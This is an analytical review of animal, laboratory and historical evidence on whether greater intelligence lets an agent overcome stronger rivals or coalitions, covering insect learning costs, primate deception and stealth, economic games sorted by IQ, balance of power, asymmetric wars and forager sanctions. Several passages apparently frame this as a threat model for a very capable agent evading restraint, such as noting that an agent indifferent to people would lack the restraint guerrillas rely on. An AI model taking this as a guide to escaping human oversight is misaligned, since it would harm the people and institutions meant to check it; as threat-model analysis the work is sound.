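In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki tested how well the larvae of flies selected for learning competed for food. They raised these larvae alongside larvae of a reference strain, with too little food for all of them, and did the same with larvae from control populations not selected for learning. The larvae from the selected populations consistently did worse against the reference strain than the control larvae did.

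Inbreeding probably does not explain why the better learners competed badly. Small laboratory populations become inbred, which often weakens the animals, and selection could have made this worse by leaving fewer parents in each generation. To test this, Mery and Kawecki crossed the selected populations with one another, and the control populations with one another. Separate populations usually accumulate different harmful genes, so the offspring of such crosses should regain their vigour if inbreeding was the problem. Crossing made no difference to how well the larvae competed.

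The disadvantage therefore seems to come from building the ability to learn. Mery and Kawecki had selected adults for learning, but the disadvantage appeared in larvae that had not yet needed to learn. The rival larvae ate the same food and could not recognise a better learner, let alone attack it. Biologists call such a disadvantage a constitutive cost, which an animal bears even if it never learns anything, as opposed to an induced cost, which arises each time it learns. The nerve tissue needed for better learning may take up resources that a larva would otherwise use to grow. But the experiment did not trace how resources were used, and *Nematode mind*, a review of research on learning in worms, warns that two traits can be negatively correlated for other reasons. For example, one gene might both improve memory and slow down feeding.

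Selection for traits other than learning can also make fruit flies worse competitors. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete for Limited Rich Food* reports that this happened when researchers selected flies for fast development or for resistance to disease. In the paper's own experiment, however, flies became better competitors after 84 generations on poor food.

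Some animals may lose very little by becoming better learners. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. Females spent an hour with pupae on either blue or yellow paper. A day later, the researchers released them ten at a time into a T-shaped maze with blue on one side and yellow on the other. In four populations, only the females that learned best became the parents of the next generation. In four others, the researchers chose the parents at random. Ten generations of selection raised the share of wasps that went to the colour they had seen with the pupae from about 62% to 67%.

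The selected wasps were as large and as fat as the others, and produced as many eggs and offspring. Their death rate was 22% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 69% higher. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a substantial increase either.

Liefting and colleagues found one sign that better learning has a disadvantage. For 22 generations, they stopped selecting one group of the wasps for learning ability but kept selecting another group once every six or seven generations. Afterward, the first group learned better than the controls but worse than the second group. They inferred that learning ability slowly declines without selection and so must have some disadvantage. But the second group had been through three more rounds of selection, which may have improved its learning, so the first group need not have lost any ability.

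The wasp and fly results may be compatible, because the wasps never had to compete for scarce food. *Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity underlie the evolution of parasitoid resistance* reports that when researchers bred three species of fruit fly to resist parasitic wasps, the larvae competed as well as control larvae if food was plentiful. With a tenth as much food, however, they survived less than half as often as the controls in two of the species and about a third as often in the other.

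Good learners may also do worse in the long run. Liefting and colleagues mention an earlier finding that bumblebees that learned faster had shorter foraging careers and collected less food over their lifetimes.

### Monkeys that "play dumb"

A fly larva can't hold another larva back for being clever. Monkeys live in groups where each knows the others' rank, and low-ranking monkeys usually give up food to dominant ones without a fight, as the evolutionary models predict.

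Drea and Wallen (1999), in *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups*, studied how social rank affects what a monkey does with its knowledge. They trained a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys to separate on command into two groups, one of high-ranking families and one of low-ranking families. The monkeys then had to learn which colours led to food, working on one problem with the whole colony present and on another in their separate groups. Afterwards, Drea and Wallen gave them the same problems again with the conditions reversed.

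The high-ranking monkeys did well in every condition. The low-ranking monkeys did well only when the high-ranking ones were absent, whichever condition came first. They had therefore learned the colours, despite their poor results in the mixed colony. Attacks were rare, so Drea and Wallen concluded that the low-ranking monkeys were probably holding back voluntarily.

The rarity of attacks is weak evidence for this, because a monkey that expects a bite for reaching for the food has good reason to leave it alone, even if no other monkey has bitten it for months. A low-ranking monkey might also be too busy watching the dominant animals to attend to the colours, or too anxious to remember them. The mixed colony was also more crowded, although crowding did not seem to trouble the high-ranking monkeys.

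"Playing dumb" suggests that the monkeys were concealing what they knew, perhaps so that others couldn't take advantage of it, but the experiment can't distinguish this from not daring to take food. Either way, the low-ranking monkeys gained little from knowing the right colour while the others were there.

Low rank does not always have this effect. *Influences of demographic, seasonal, and social factors on automated touchscreen computer use* reports on another large group of rhesus monkeys that could train on touchscreens. Low-ranking monkeys were not significantly less likely than others to complete the training, though they tended to take longer. Middle-ranking monkeys were more likely to complete it than high-ranking ones. Dominant monkeys can drive others away from a screen, but apparently they left the screens free often enough for the others to learn.

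### Taking food when nobody is looking

A low-ranking animal may obtain more by choosing when to act. Gomez-Melara, Acosta-Naranjo and colleagues put out food for three free-ranging groups of macaques and recorded which animals took it and how (*Dominance style predicts differences in food retrieval strategies*, 2021). The 53 Japanese macaques belonged to a despotic species, in which dominant animals punish challenges severely. The 33 moor macaques, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, belonged to a much more tolerant species. The 19 Barbary macaques, in Gibraltar, belonged to a species of intermediate tolerance.

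The moor macaques took food in the presence of others in 78% of trials. The Japanese and Barbary macaques did so in only about half. In all three species, subordinates were more likely than dominants to take food at the edge of the area, and to store it in their cheek pouches so that they could eat it elsewhere. Subordinate Japanese macaques also used several tactics more often than subordinate moor macaques did:

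- They took food when the dominant animal had its back turned.
- They picked food up while walking past, without slowing down or stretching out an arm.
- They took food while dominant animals were attacking someone else.

The last tactic differed most between the species. According to the statistical model that Gomez-Melara and colleagues fitted, the odds of a subordinate using it were nearly three times as high in the Japanese macaques as in the Barbary macaques, and about twenty times as high as in the moor macaques. But dominant animals in a despotic species probably attack others more often, which would give subordinates more chances to use the tactic.

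The study had only one group of each species, so something other than species might explain a group's behaviour. Group size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the Barbary group was the smallest but used the tactics more than the moor group did. Gomez-Melara and colleagues also point out that a monkey could learn all these tactics by trial and error, without understanding what another monkey sees or knows.

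An experiment with Tonkean macaques, another tolerant species, comes closer to testing such understanding. Canteloup, Piraux and colleagues (2016, *Do Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) perceive what conspecifics do and do not see*) put one slice of banana on top of a concrete block and another inside a second block. A subordinate on one side could see both slices, but a dominant animal on the other side could see only the one on top. When both were let in at once, the subordinates tended to head for the hidden slice. They did the same when they entered slightly earlier and had to choose before seeing where the dominant would go. Dominant animals showed no preference when they could see both slices and their rivals could see only one.

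The subordinates might still have been responding to something in the dominants' behaviour, such as the direction they were facing, which Canteloup and colleagues accept they did not completely rule out. Two monkeys also supplied more than four-fifths of the subordinates' trials, so the result may depend heavily on what those two had learned.

Since a tolerant species can do this too, the Japanese macaques may have used stealth more often because they needed it more. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* supports this explanation, reporting that tolerant Barbary macaques and despotic rhesus macaques were about equally good at following another individual's gaze, working out what it knew and recognising its goals.

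The Scientist describes wild capuchins in Argentina that gave alarm calls when there was no apparent danger. These calls may let low-ranking animals get food they couldn't otherwise reach. Similarly, vervet monkeys can escape a losing fight by giving the leopard alarm.

### Chimpanzees that deny food to a dominant rival

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food* (Kaufhold, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra food a subordinate gained by being clever, which none of the macaque studies did. The experiment tested ten chimpanzees at a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. Each subject could pull a rope to drop food onto a seesaw, which carried it to one side or the other. A more dominant chimpanzee could also reach the food on one side, but only the subject could reach it on the other. Before releasing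 the food, the subject could pull another rope to tilt the seesaw the other way.

The chimpanzees tilted the seesaw in 26% of trials when it pointed towards the shared side, but in only 10% when it already pointed towards the private side, so they weren't just pulling every rope they found. The pattern was the same in their first test session, although they had trained a lot with the ropes before then.

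The table shows the average amounts each chimpanzee got when the seesaw began by pointing towards the shared side.

| Food | What the subordinate did | Subordinate got | Dominant got |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of banana | Released it to the shared side | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One piece of banana | Tilted the seesaw first | 0.97 | 0 |
| Five peanuts | Released them to the shared side | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Five peanuts | Tilted the seesaw first | 3.7 | 0.1 |

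Tilting the seesaw almost quadrupled the subordinate's share of the banana, but the subordinates didn't tilt it in about three-quarters of these trials. If they tilted it as often for banana as for food in general, they got an average of about 44% of the banana that would have gone to the shared side. They could have had 97% by tilting it every time.

Self-control seems to have been one obstacle. In half the trials, the chimpanzee had to walk past the rope that released the food to reach the one that tilted the seesaw. The chimpanzees tilted the seesaw, in either direction, in only 7% of these trials, compared with 28% of the trials in which they started near the tilting rope. Only four of the ten ever tilted it when they had to pass the food rope first, and two never tilted it at all. A chimpanzee may know how to keep a rival from the food and still be unable to resist the quicker option.

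Kaufhold and colleagues could not tell whether the chimpanzees wanted more food or to avoid a confrontation. The weaker chimpanzee also had an advantage besides intelligence, since the experimenters gave it control of the seesaw and gave the dominant one no rope to pull. Wild chimpanzees don't appear to build barriers to keep others away from food, so a subordinate in the wild would rarely have such a good opportunity.

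### Are clever birds poor competitors?

Research on wild birds suggests that good problem-solvers and good competitors may be different individuals. In *Personality and problem-solving performance explain competitive ability in the wild*, Cole and Quinn (2011) briefly took wild great tits into captivity to test how well they solved a new problem and how readily they explored unfamiliar surroundings. They then released the birds and observed how well each competed at feeders with restricted access. Good problem-solvers tended to be poor competitors, while birds that explored more were better competitors and got more food.

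In *Do personality and innovativeness influence competitive ability?*, O'Shea and colleagues (2017) tested great tits first alone and then in pairs. They investigated whether cleverness makes a bird compete badly, as better learning seems to do to fly larvae, or whether a bird that can't win at the feeder has to become inventive. A bird's success at pulling a lever when alone did not significantly predict how well it competed. But when two birds were together, the less competitive one was more likely to get food by working out how to pull a string. This fits the explanation that losing birds have to become inventive, because a bird that can feed freely has less to gain from pulling a string than one whose rival keeps it off the feeder.

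Black-capped chickadees, relatives of the great tit, seem to contradict both explanations. For *Characterizing innovators*, Prasher, Evans and colleagues (2019) caught 70 of them in and around Ottawa and gave each bird two puzzles in a cage by itself. The bird had to pull out a lever to make two worms fall from a tube, and tear through paper covering a dish of food. The researchers later worked out the birds' ranks from radio-tag records of which birds displaced others at feeders with a single perch.

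Dominant chickadees were better at pulling the lever, especially those from rural areas, but rank made no clear difference to ripping paper. The lever evidence is fragile because the analysis included only 38 birds with known ranks, 17 of them rural. The finding that rank mattered more in rural birds was statistically significant only after Prasher and colleagues excluded one unusually influential observation.

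Age may be the real explanation, because adult chickadees usually outrank young ones and were also better at pulling the lever. The adults may have had more practice handling objects, or may have tried more useful movements. Previous studies of rank have had mixed results. Prasher and colleagues cite findings that subordinates were more inventive in chimpanzees and meerkats, and others that rank made no difference in pigeons or spotted hyenas.

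The puzzles are also a poor measure of intelligence, if intelligence means skill across many situations. A chickadee that solved one puzzle was no more likely to solve the other. A bird might be good with levers because it is strong, unafraid of new objects or used to pulling at bark. The great tit and chickadee results therefore show little about how a generally more intelligent bird would fare against its rivals.

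Birds that lose contests at a feeder do not necessarily raise fewer young. Cole, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, in *Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*, tested 468 great tits on a new problem and then followed their breeding. According to a summary by Cauchard (2013), females that solved the problem laid more eggs and fledged more young, but were also more likely to desert their nests.

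### Small differences and large ones

All these comparisons are between members of the same species, whose abilities differ very little. Ten generations of breeding gave the wasps an advantage of about five percentage points in choosing a colour. In the monkey and chimpanzee experiments, researchers did not deliberately match a more intelligent animal against a less intelligent one. Two of the three dominant chimpanzees in the seesaw experiment also took part as subordinates. Their ability to work out how to redirect the food helped them in one role, but their opponents had much the same kind of mind.

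Rank can outweigh differences in intelligence of this size, but we can't estimate from these experiments how large a difference would outweigh rank. Extending the trend could be misleading. Beyond a certain gap in fighting ability, ownership no longer protects the weaker animal. There might be a similar threshold for intelligence, if intelligence made an animal much better at winning fights or at getting food without them.

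By far the widest gap in intelligence in these studies was between the animals and the researchers. Drea and Wallen got 55 monkeys, which could have injured them badly, to sort themselves by rank on command. The monkeys' numbers, teeth and alliances did not give them control of the food. But besides their intelligence, the researchers had fences, a supply of food and training methods that many others had developed before them. If they had met the monkeys in a forest with no equipment, they would have been just as intelligent but would have had much less control over them.

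## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike the researchers who studied monkeys and chimpanzees, economists have deliberately matched more intelligent people with less intelligent ones. They give volunteers a reasoning test, use the scores to decide who plays with whom, and pay everyone based on how well they do in games. This lets them separate what a person earns through her own ability from what she earns because of the people around her.

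### Playing with clever partners

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied students at the University of Warwick who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The students first took Raven's matrices, a test in which they completed visual patterns. On a later day, those who scored above the median played with one another, and so did those who scored below it. Nobody told them the reason for the grouping.

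In each round, two players earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other earned 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Otherwise the match ended and each player got a new partner. A player who defected against a cooperative partner earned 2 extra units in that round. But she could expect three more rounds with that partner, and if the partner never cooperated again, she would earn 23 fewer units in each of them than if both had kept cooperating.

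High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies the students used in their last five matches and how much those strategies earned.

| | High-scoring groups | Low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Players who always defected | 4% | 44% |
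| Average earnings per round | 46.3 | 33.0 |
| Earnings from the best strategy in that group | 46.9 | 36.4 |

The best strategy in both groups was to cooperate at first but punish defection, as tit-for-tat does. A low scorer who used it would have earned 3.4 units a round more than her group's average, but the average high scorer earned 13.3 units more than the average low scorer. Part of this gap came from practice, because the high scorers decided faster and played more matches. When both groups had played the same number of rounds, the strategy's advantage was 3.2 units and the gap between the groups was 6.3, so the best strategy in a low-scoring group would still have earned less than the average player in a high-scoring one.

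The low scorers seemed no more selfish, but they were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, when the extra 2 units were tempting and the later losses easy to overlook. These defections made up only about 2.5% of all choices after mutual cooperation, but each could spoil the rest of a match. In a stag hunt, a game in which nobody can gain by deserting a cooperative partner, both groups soon settled on cooperation.

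The high scorers cooperated mainly when it benefited them, and were not especially kind. When the chance of another round was only 50%, about 60% of them always defected, compared with 77% of the low scorers.

### What high scorers lose in mixed groups

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a second experiment, which directly compared sorted and mixed groups. It used the same payoffs with 214 people in Heidelberg, about half in each type of group.

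In the first 20 matches, the low-scoring groups earned 5.6 units a round less than the mixed groups, and the high-scoring groups earned 2.5 units more. The low-scoring and high-scoring groups had the same number of members, so mixing raised average earnings by about 1.5 units a round. A high scorer probably lost less than 2.5 units a round by playing in a mixed group, because the mixed groups' average includes low scorers, who are unlikely to have earned more than the high scorers. After the twentieth match, the high-scoring groups no longer earned significantly more than the mixed ones.

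Low scorers changed their behaviour more than high scorers did. Always defecting was the most likely strategy for 29% of them in sorted groups but only 13% in mixed groups. They also made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies in mixed groups. High scorers were less forgiving in mixed groups, meaning that they were less likely to cooperate after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with an evolutionary model in which players sometimes make mistakes. Forgiving a partner is worthwhile if it restores cooperation, but it is worth less if another mistake soon ends that cooperation.

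In the unsorted groups at Warwick, high scorers earned more than low scorers at first, but the difference mostly disappeared. Proto and colleagues took this as a sign that the high scorers had not exploited the others. However, the high scorers had almost nothing to gain by exploitation, because no player could earn more than 50 units in a round and two cooperating players already earned 48 each. In Heidelberg a unit was worth 0.4 cents, so a player who exploited a cooperator perfectly would have earned less than a cent more per round than by cooperating.

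The rules also stopped high scorers from choosing one another as partners. Otherwise, they could have kept the earnings of a high-scoring group and left the low scorers to play among themselves. The gap in ability was also not very large. The low scorers in Heidelberg had IQs of about 76 to 106 and the high scorers about 102 to 127, so the two groups overlapped.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players how intelligent their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. They also studied the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, like a couple choosing a film to see together. When the two outcomes paid the players fairly similar amounts, the more intelligent players tried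 to force the one they preferred, and pairs coordinated less often. Knowing that a partner was more intelligent evidently did not reliably make people give way. Cooperation did not obviously drop in two early sessions at Warwick where students learned their own scores and their session's average, but two sessions may well be too few to detect such an effect.

### Guessing what others will guess

A guessing game with a fixed prize is constant-sum, so players can't increase their total earnings by helping each other, as they can in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Dev, Elsa and Flora each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to 70% of the average. Dev chooses 50 because it is in the middle. Elsa expects the others to choose about 50, so she chooses 35, which is 70% of 50. The table shows how Flora does with three different choices.

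| Flora's number | 70% of the average | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25.9 | Flora |
| 9 | 21.9 | Flora |
| 0 | 19.8 | Elsa |

If all three were perfect reasoners and knew it, they would all choose 0, because at any higher average someone could do better by going lower. But if Flora chooses 0 against Dev and Elsa, she loses to Elsa, who has reasoned only one step. Flora does best by thinking slightly further than Elsa, as in the game with the travellers' suitcases, but any whole number from 9 to 34 wins. If she starts from 50 and multiplies by 0.7 at each step, she still wins after four steps, with 12, but loses after five, with about 8.

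Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, had people play a game of this kind repeatedly. Those with higher cognitive ability chose numbers closer to the equilibrium and earned more. They kept this advantage even as play approached the equilibrium, where even a player who predicted the others' choices perfectly would have nothing to exploit.

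The more able players also reasoned further when their opponents were more able. In a 2014 version of the paper, Gill and Prowse reported that less able players did not adjust in this way. Playing this game well therefore includes judging how far other people will reason. Agreeable and emotionally stable players also did better, but cognitive ability affected behaviour more strongly.

The guessing game favoured the intelligent player more than the prisoner's dilemma did. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments at Warwick and Heidelberg, a high scorer's earnings depended on having partners who could also carry out a cooperative strategy, whereas weaker opponents made the guessing game easier to win. But the guessing game had a fixed number of prizes, so even a player who predicted everyone perfectly could do no more than win every round.

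### Negotiation

A negotiator can do well by getting a larger share of the gains from a deal or by increasing those gains. Suppose a woman would sell her van for as little as £4,000, and the buyer would pay up to £5,000. If they discuss only the price, they are dividing £1,000. But if the buyer would pay £300 more to have the van a week early, and giving it up early would cost the seller £100, early delivery raises the total gain to £1,200. A seller who notices this and ends up £100 better off may have left the buyer £100 better off too. If she had gained the £100 by pushing up the price instead, the buyer would have lost £100.

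In a 2013 meta-analysis, Sudeep Sharma, William Bottom and Hillary Anger Elfenbein treated a negotiator's own earnings and the pair's joint earnings as separate outcomes. They found that differences between individuals matter in negotiation and that cognitive ability helps predict the results. Earlier reviews and textbooks had mostly concluded that such differences hardly matter.

Intelligence may help negotiators mainly by letting them find deals that are better for both sides. In 1998, Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman reported that cognitive ability made no difference when people bargained over a single price, but led to much better joint outcomes when they had several issues to trade. This makes sense if each side knows the worst terms it would accept. The buyer doesn't have to be clever to refuse £5,100 for the van, and Fearon's bargaining range limits a state's demands in the same way.

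In a typical negotiation experiment, the researchers also set those worst acceptable terms in each person's written instructions. Outside the laboratory, an intelligent seller could look for another buyer first. If she found one who offered £4,700, the first buyer could no longer get the van for less, however well he bargained. Experiments with fixed instructions leave out this use of intelligence, which may matter more than bargaining skill.

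### Refusing a bad offer

Press and Dyson compared extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment on the game in 1982. In *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), the economist Colin Camerer summarised the many experiments that followed. Most proposers offered 40% to 50% of the money. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny, but people refused offers below 20% about half the time.

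Refusing £2 out of £10 costs the responder £2 and the proposer £8. The players are usually anonymous and meet only once, so the responder can't expect a better offer next time. But proposers know that people refuse low offers, so they have reason to offer more.

Suppose that, when splitting £10, half of all responders would accept as little as £2, another 45% would insist on at least £4, and the remaining 5% on £5. A proposer who can't tell them apart earns £4 on average by offering £2, £5.70 by offering £4, and £5 by offering £5. If he were intelligent enough to know exactly what each person would accept, he would average £6.95. That is £1.25 more than he could earn without this knowledge, but much less than the £9.99 he could get if everyone accepted a penny.

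Some proposers may want to be fair. Researchers can test this with the dictator game, in which the other person cannot refuse. In a 2011 review of these experiments, Christoph Engel found that people gave away about 28% on average. This is well below the usual ultimatum offer, so fear of refusal probably accounts for much of the difference.

Larger sums weaken this limit. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game in villages in north-east India with far more money than earlier experimenters had used, and encouraged proposers to make low offers. As the sums grew, responders became less likely to refuse an offer of the same percentage, and the refusal rate approached zero. Someone who would give up £2 to punish an insulting offer may be unwilling to give up £2,000.

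The responder's power also comes entirely from the rules. The proposer can't take the money without her consent, and he can't threaten to hurt her if she refuses. By refusing, she can stop him from getting any of the £10, but she can't take away anything he already owns.

Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald used a less restrictive design in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Their players first won different amounts of money, and could then pay to destroy some of what the others had. Most of them did, and the richer a player was, the more the others destroyed. The experiment may overstate how much others can limit anyone who gets ahead, because the richer players could not spend some of their winnings on protecting the rest, as they could have outside a laboratory.

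## The historical record of strong and weak groups

Unlike players in a laboratory, states can pay for protection, make alliances, hide their plans and fight for decades. But history includes both sweeping conquests and small nations that held out, so single cases can be picked to support either view. Studies that count many cases are less open to this problem, though it still matters how the researchers chose what to count.

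### How often one state dominated the rest

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that one state can rarely dominate the others for long. As it grows stronger, its rivals ally against it or copy the methods that made it strong. Political scientists call both responses balancing. European history fits this well, since coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. But Waltz drew the theory from European history, so those cases can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere.

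In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) chose eight case studies from systems of states that most scholars of international relations hardly knew: the Middle East in the time of Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek states during Rome's rise, Rome's own expansion, ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They classed a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it. They write that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

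The book also has a larger count, which covers more than forty systems over 7,500 years, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019). Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional because no single power dominated it. Nexon reviewed four books in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) and also concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international relations.

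This doesn't mean that a state trying to dominate its neighbours has an even chance of success, because Kaufman and colleagues count decades, not attempts. A single success that produces a three-century empire adds thirty unbalanced decades to the total. A decade also counts as balanced if no state tried to dominate.

Balancing can fail because each state leaves the fighting to others, as Olson's theory predicts. Kaufman and colleagues suggest other reasons. States may be unsure which rival is the real threat, and opposing the old dominant power may clear the way for a new one. Copying a rival's reforms is also hard when powerful people at home would lose from them. And a state that governs conquered land well grows stronger with each conquest, leaving its rivals less and less time to respond.

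Qin, the state that unified China, benefited from several of these. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, argued in earlier work that Qin combined thorough reforms at home with ruthless efforts to divide its enemies. One of its last serious opponents was Li Mu, a general from neighbouring Zhao whom Qin's armies had failed to defeat. According to the traditional history, Qin bribed a minister at the Zhao court to accuse Li Mu of plotting rebellion, and the king had him killed. Qin took Zhao's capital soon afterwards. This supports the view that a clever agent can break up the opposition it faces.

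China dominated its neighbors, but according to an article from Oxford University Press, its rulers, with a few exceptions, did not try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan. They gave gifts in exchange for tribute and let those countries govern themselves. The article also wrongly claims that China never broke up again after 221 BCE. Rival states divided it for most of the period from 220 to 589 CE, for example.

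Whether a state's power is on land or at sea also seems to affect how much opposition it meets. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) reported that Europe's great powers regularly opposed any land power that came close to dominating the continent, but did not oppose sea powers that posed a comparable threat to dominate the wider world. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading sea power when power at sea became more concentrated. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

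Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. If this is right, an agent that grows rich by trading may become very powerful before anyone organises against it. But most of the leading sea powers' partners kept their independence, so those partners may have judged correctly that they had less to fear.

### Wars between very unequal sides

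Even a state with no allies may be able to hold off a much stronger one. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998, mostly from a standard data set. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the other side's. A country would qualify with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent.

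The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Its success rate rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to more than half after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to how the two sides' strategies interact. A side can use a direct strategy, which aims to destroy or hold off the enemy's armed forces, or an indirect one, which aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, meaning attacks on civilians and other systematic violations of the laws of war.

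| Stronger side's strategy | Weaker side's strategy | Predicted winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Stronger | US troops against North Vietnam's regular units |
| Direct | Guerrilla | Weaker | US search-and-destroy missions in South Vietnam |
| Barbarism | Direct | Weaker | US bombing of North Vietnam |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla | Stronger | British concentration camps in the South African War |

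When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite kinds, the weaker side won 63% of the time. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thinks this delay defeats the stronger side. Its leaders promise a quick victory, and as the war goes on they must either escalate or look incompetent, until people at home demand an end to the war.

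His own figures suggest that this explains only a minority of the upsets. They imply that the two sides used opposite strategies in only about 22 of the wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. The weaker side also won about 36 wars in which the strategies matched, where his theory predicts it would lose. Opposite strategies explain little of the trend either. They rose from 6% of wars in the first fifty years to 22% in the last fifty. If they raise the weaker side's chance of winning from 24% to 63%, this rise would have increased the weaker side's share of victories by about 6 percentage points, but the actual increase was about 40.

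Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. Long wars are more likely to end in stalemate, so this rule may explain part of the link between delay and defeat. When strategies changed during a war, he classified the war by its final phase, but a side's final strategy may depend on how well it was doing before. Guerrillas also need rough country or a friendly border to hide behind, and people willing to feed them. These would help a weaker side whatever strategy it chose.

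The 30% figure also can't be the chance that a randomly chosen weak state would win if attacked. Many weak states give in without a war, as Powell's model predicts, and the ones that fight may have had better reason to think they could win.

A win for the weaker side often meant only that the stronger side gave up and went home. In 1965 the United States had about ten times the population and armed forces of North Vietnam. The United States failed to preserve the South Vietnamese state it was fighting for, but North Vietnam could not take anything from it in America.

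Guerrilla resistance also depends on the attacker's restraint, because fighters who hide in the countryside leave their families and farms within the enemy's reach. After the British captured Bloemfontein in March 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. They fought on partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, according to Arreguín-Toft, and the Boers lost. An agent that cares nothing for the people in its way would lack the restraint that guerrillas rely on.

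If Arreguín-Toft is right about strategy, the weaker side won some of the upsets by choosing a better strategy. A stronger side that also predicted its opponent better would pick the matching strategy more often. It might still be slow to change, because an army that has trained and bought equipment for tank battles can't quickly become good at another kind of fighting.

### Nuclear weapons

A state with nuclear weapons can protect itself against a much larger one without having to outlast it in a war. France and Britain could never have matched the Soviet army, but each could have destroyed Moscow. French strategists called this the deterrence of the strong by the weak. North Korea's economy is tiny next to that of the United States, but its few dozen warheads give any American president a strong reason not to invade.

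A nuclear arsenal can deter an attack only if some of its weapons would survive it. Suppose a small state keeps 20 missiles in silos, and its enemy knows where they are and fires two warheads at each. If every warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, there is a 56% chance that at least one missile survives. If the enemy improves each warhead's chance to 95%, that probability falls to 5%, even though the small state has as many missiles as before. To avoid this vulnerability, Britain has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times since 1969. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making arsenals easier to find and destroy.

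The enemy also has to know, or at least strongly suspect, that the weapons exist. Israel has never confirmed that it has any, but its neighbours believe it does, and this is enough. A state that is attacked must also know who attacked it. Radar and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, but they would do little to trace a bomb hidden in a cargo ship.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the evidence that these weapons deter attacks comes from few cases. Nobody has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state, though this might be partly because most of them were already powerful before they got the weapons. There have been smaller attacks, as when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. In both cases a nuclear response would have been far out of proportion, so the threat of one was hard to believe.

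Nuclear weapons seem to be much better for keeping things than for taking them. In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used a military threat to demand something from another. They reported that nuclear states were no more successful than others. Matthew Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. A small arsenal may therefore prevent an invasion but still leave its owner at a disadvantage in lesser disputes.

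### How forager bands restrain a bully

In small bands of hunters and gatherers, people who want to dominate the others face an existing coalition. In "Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy" (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of several dozen small societies, many of which foraged while others farmed or kept animals. He found that people deliberately kept would-be leaders in check by criticising, mocking or ignoring anyone who gave orders. If this failed, they might move away from the person, expel them or, in extreme cases, kill them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the group dominates its strongest members.

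The anthropologist Richard Lee described both mild and lethal sanctions among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A successful hunter could expect the others to complain that his kill was a bag of bones, and one man told Lee that this was to stop young hunters from thinking of themselves as chiefs. Lee also recorded that the community ambushed a man named /Twi, who had killed three people, and all the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility. This avoided a common weakness of coalitions, because no one had to bear the blame or face the dead man's relatives alone.

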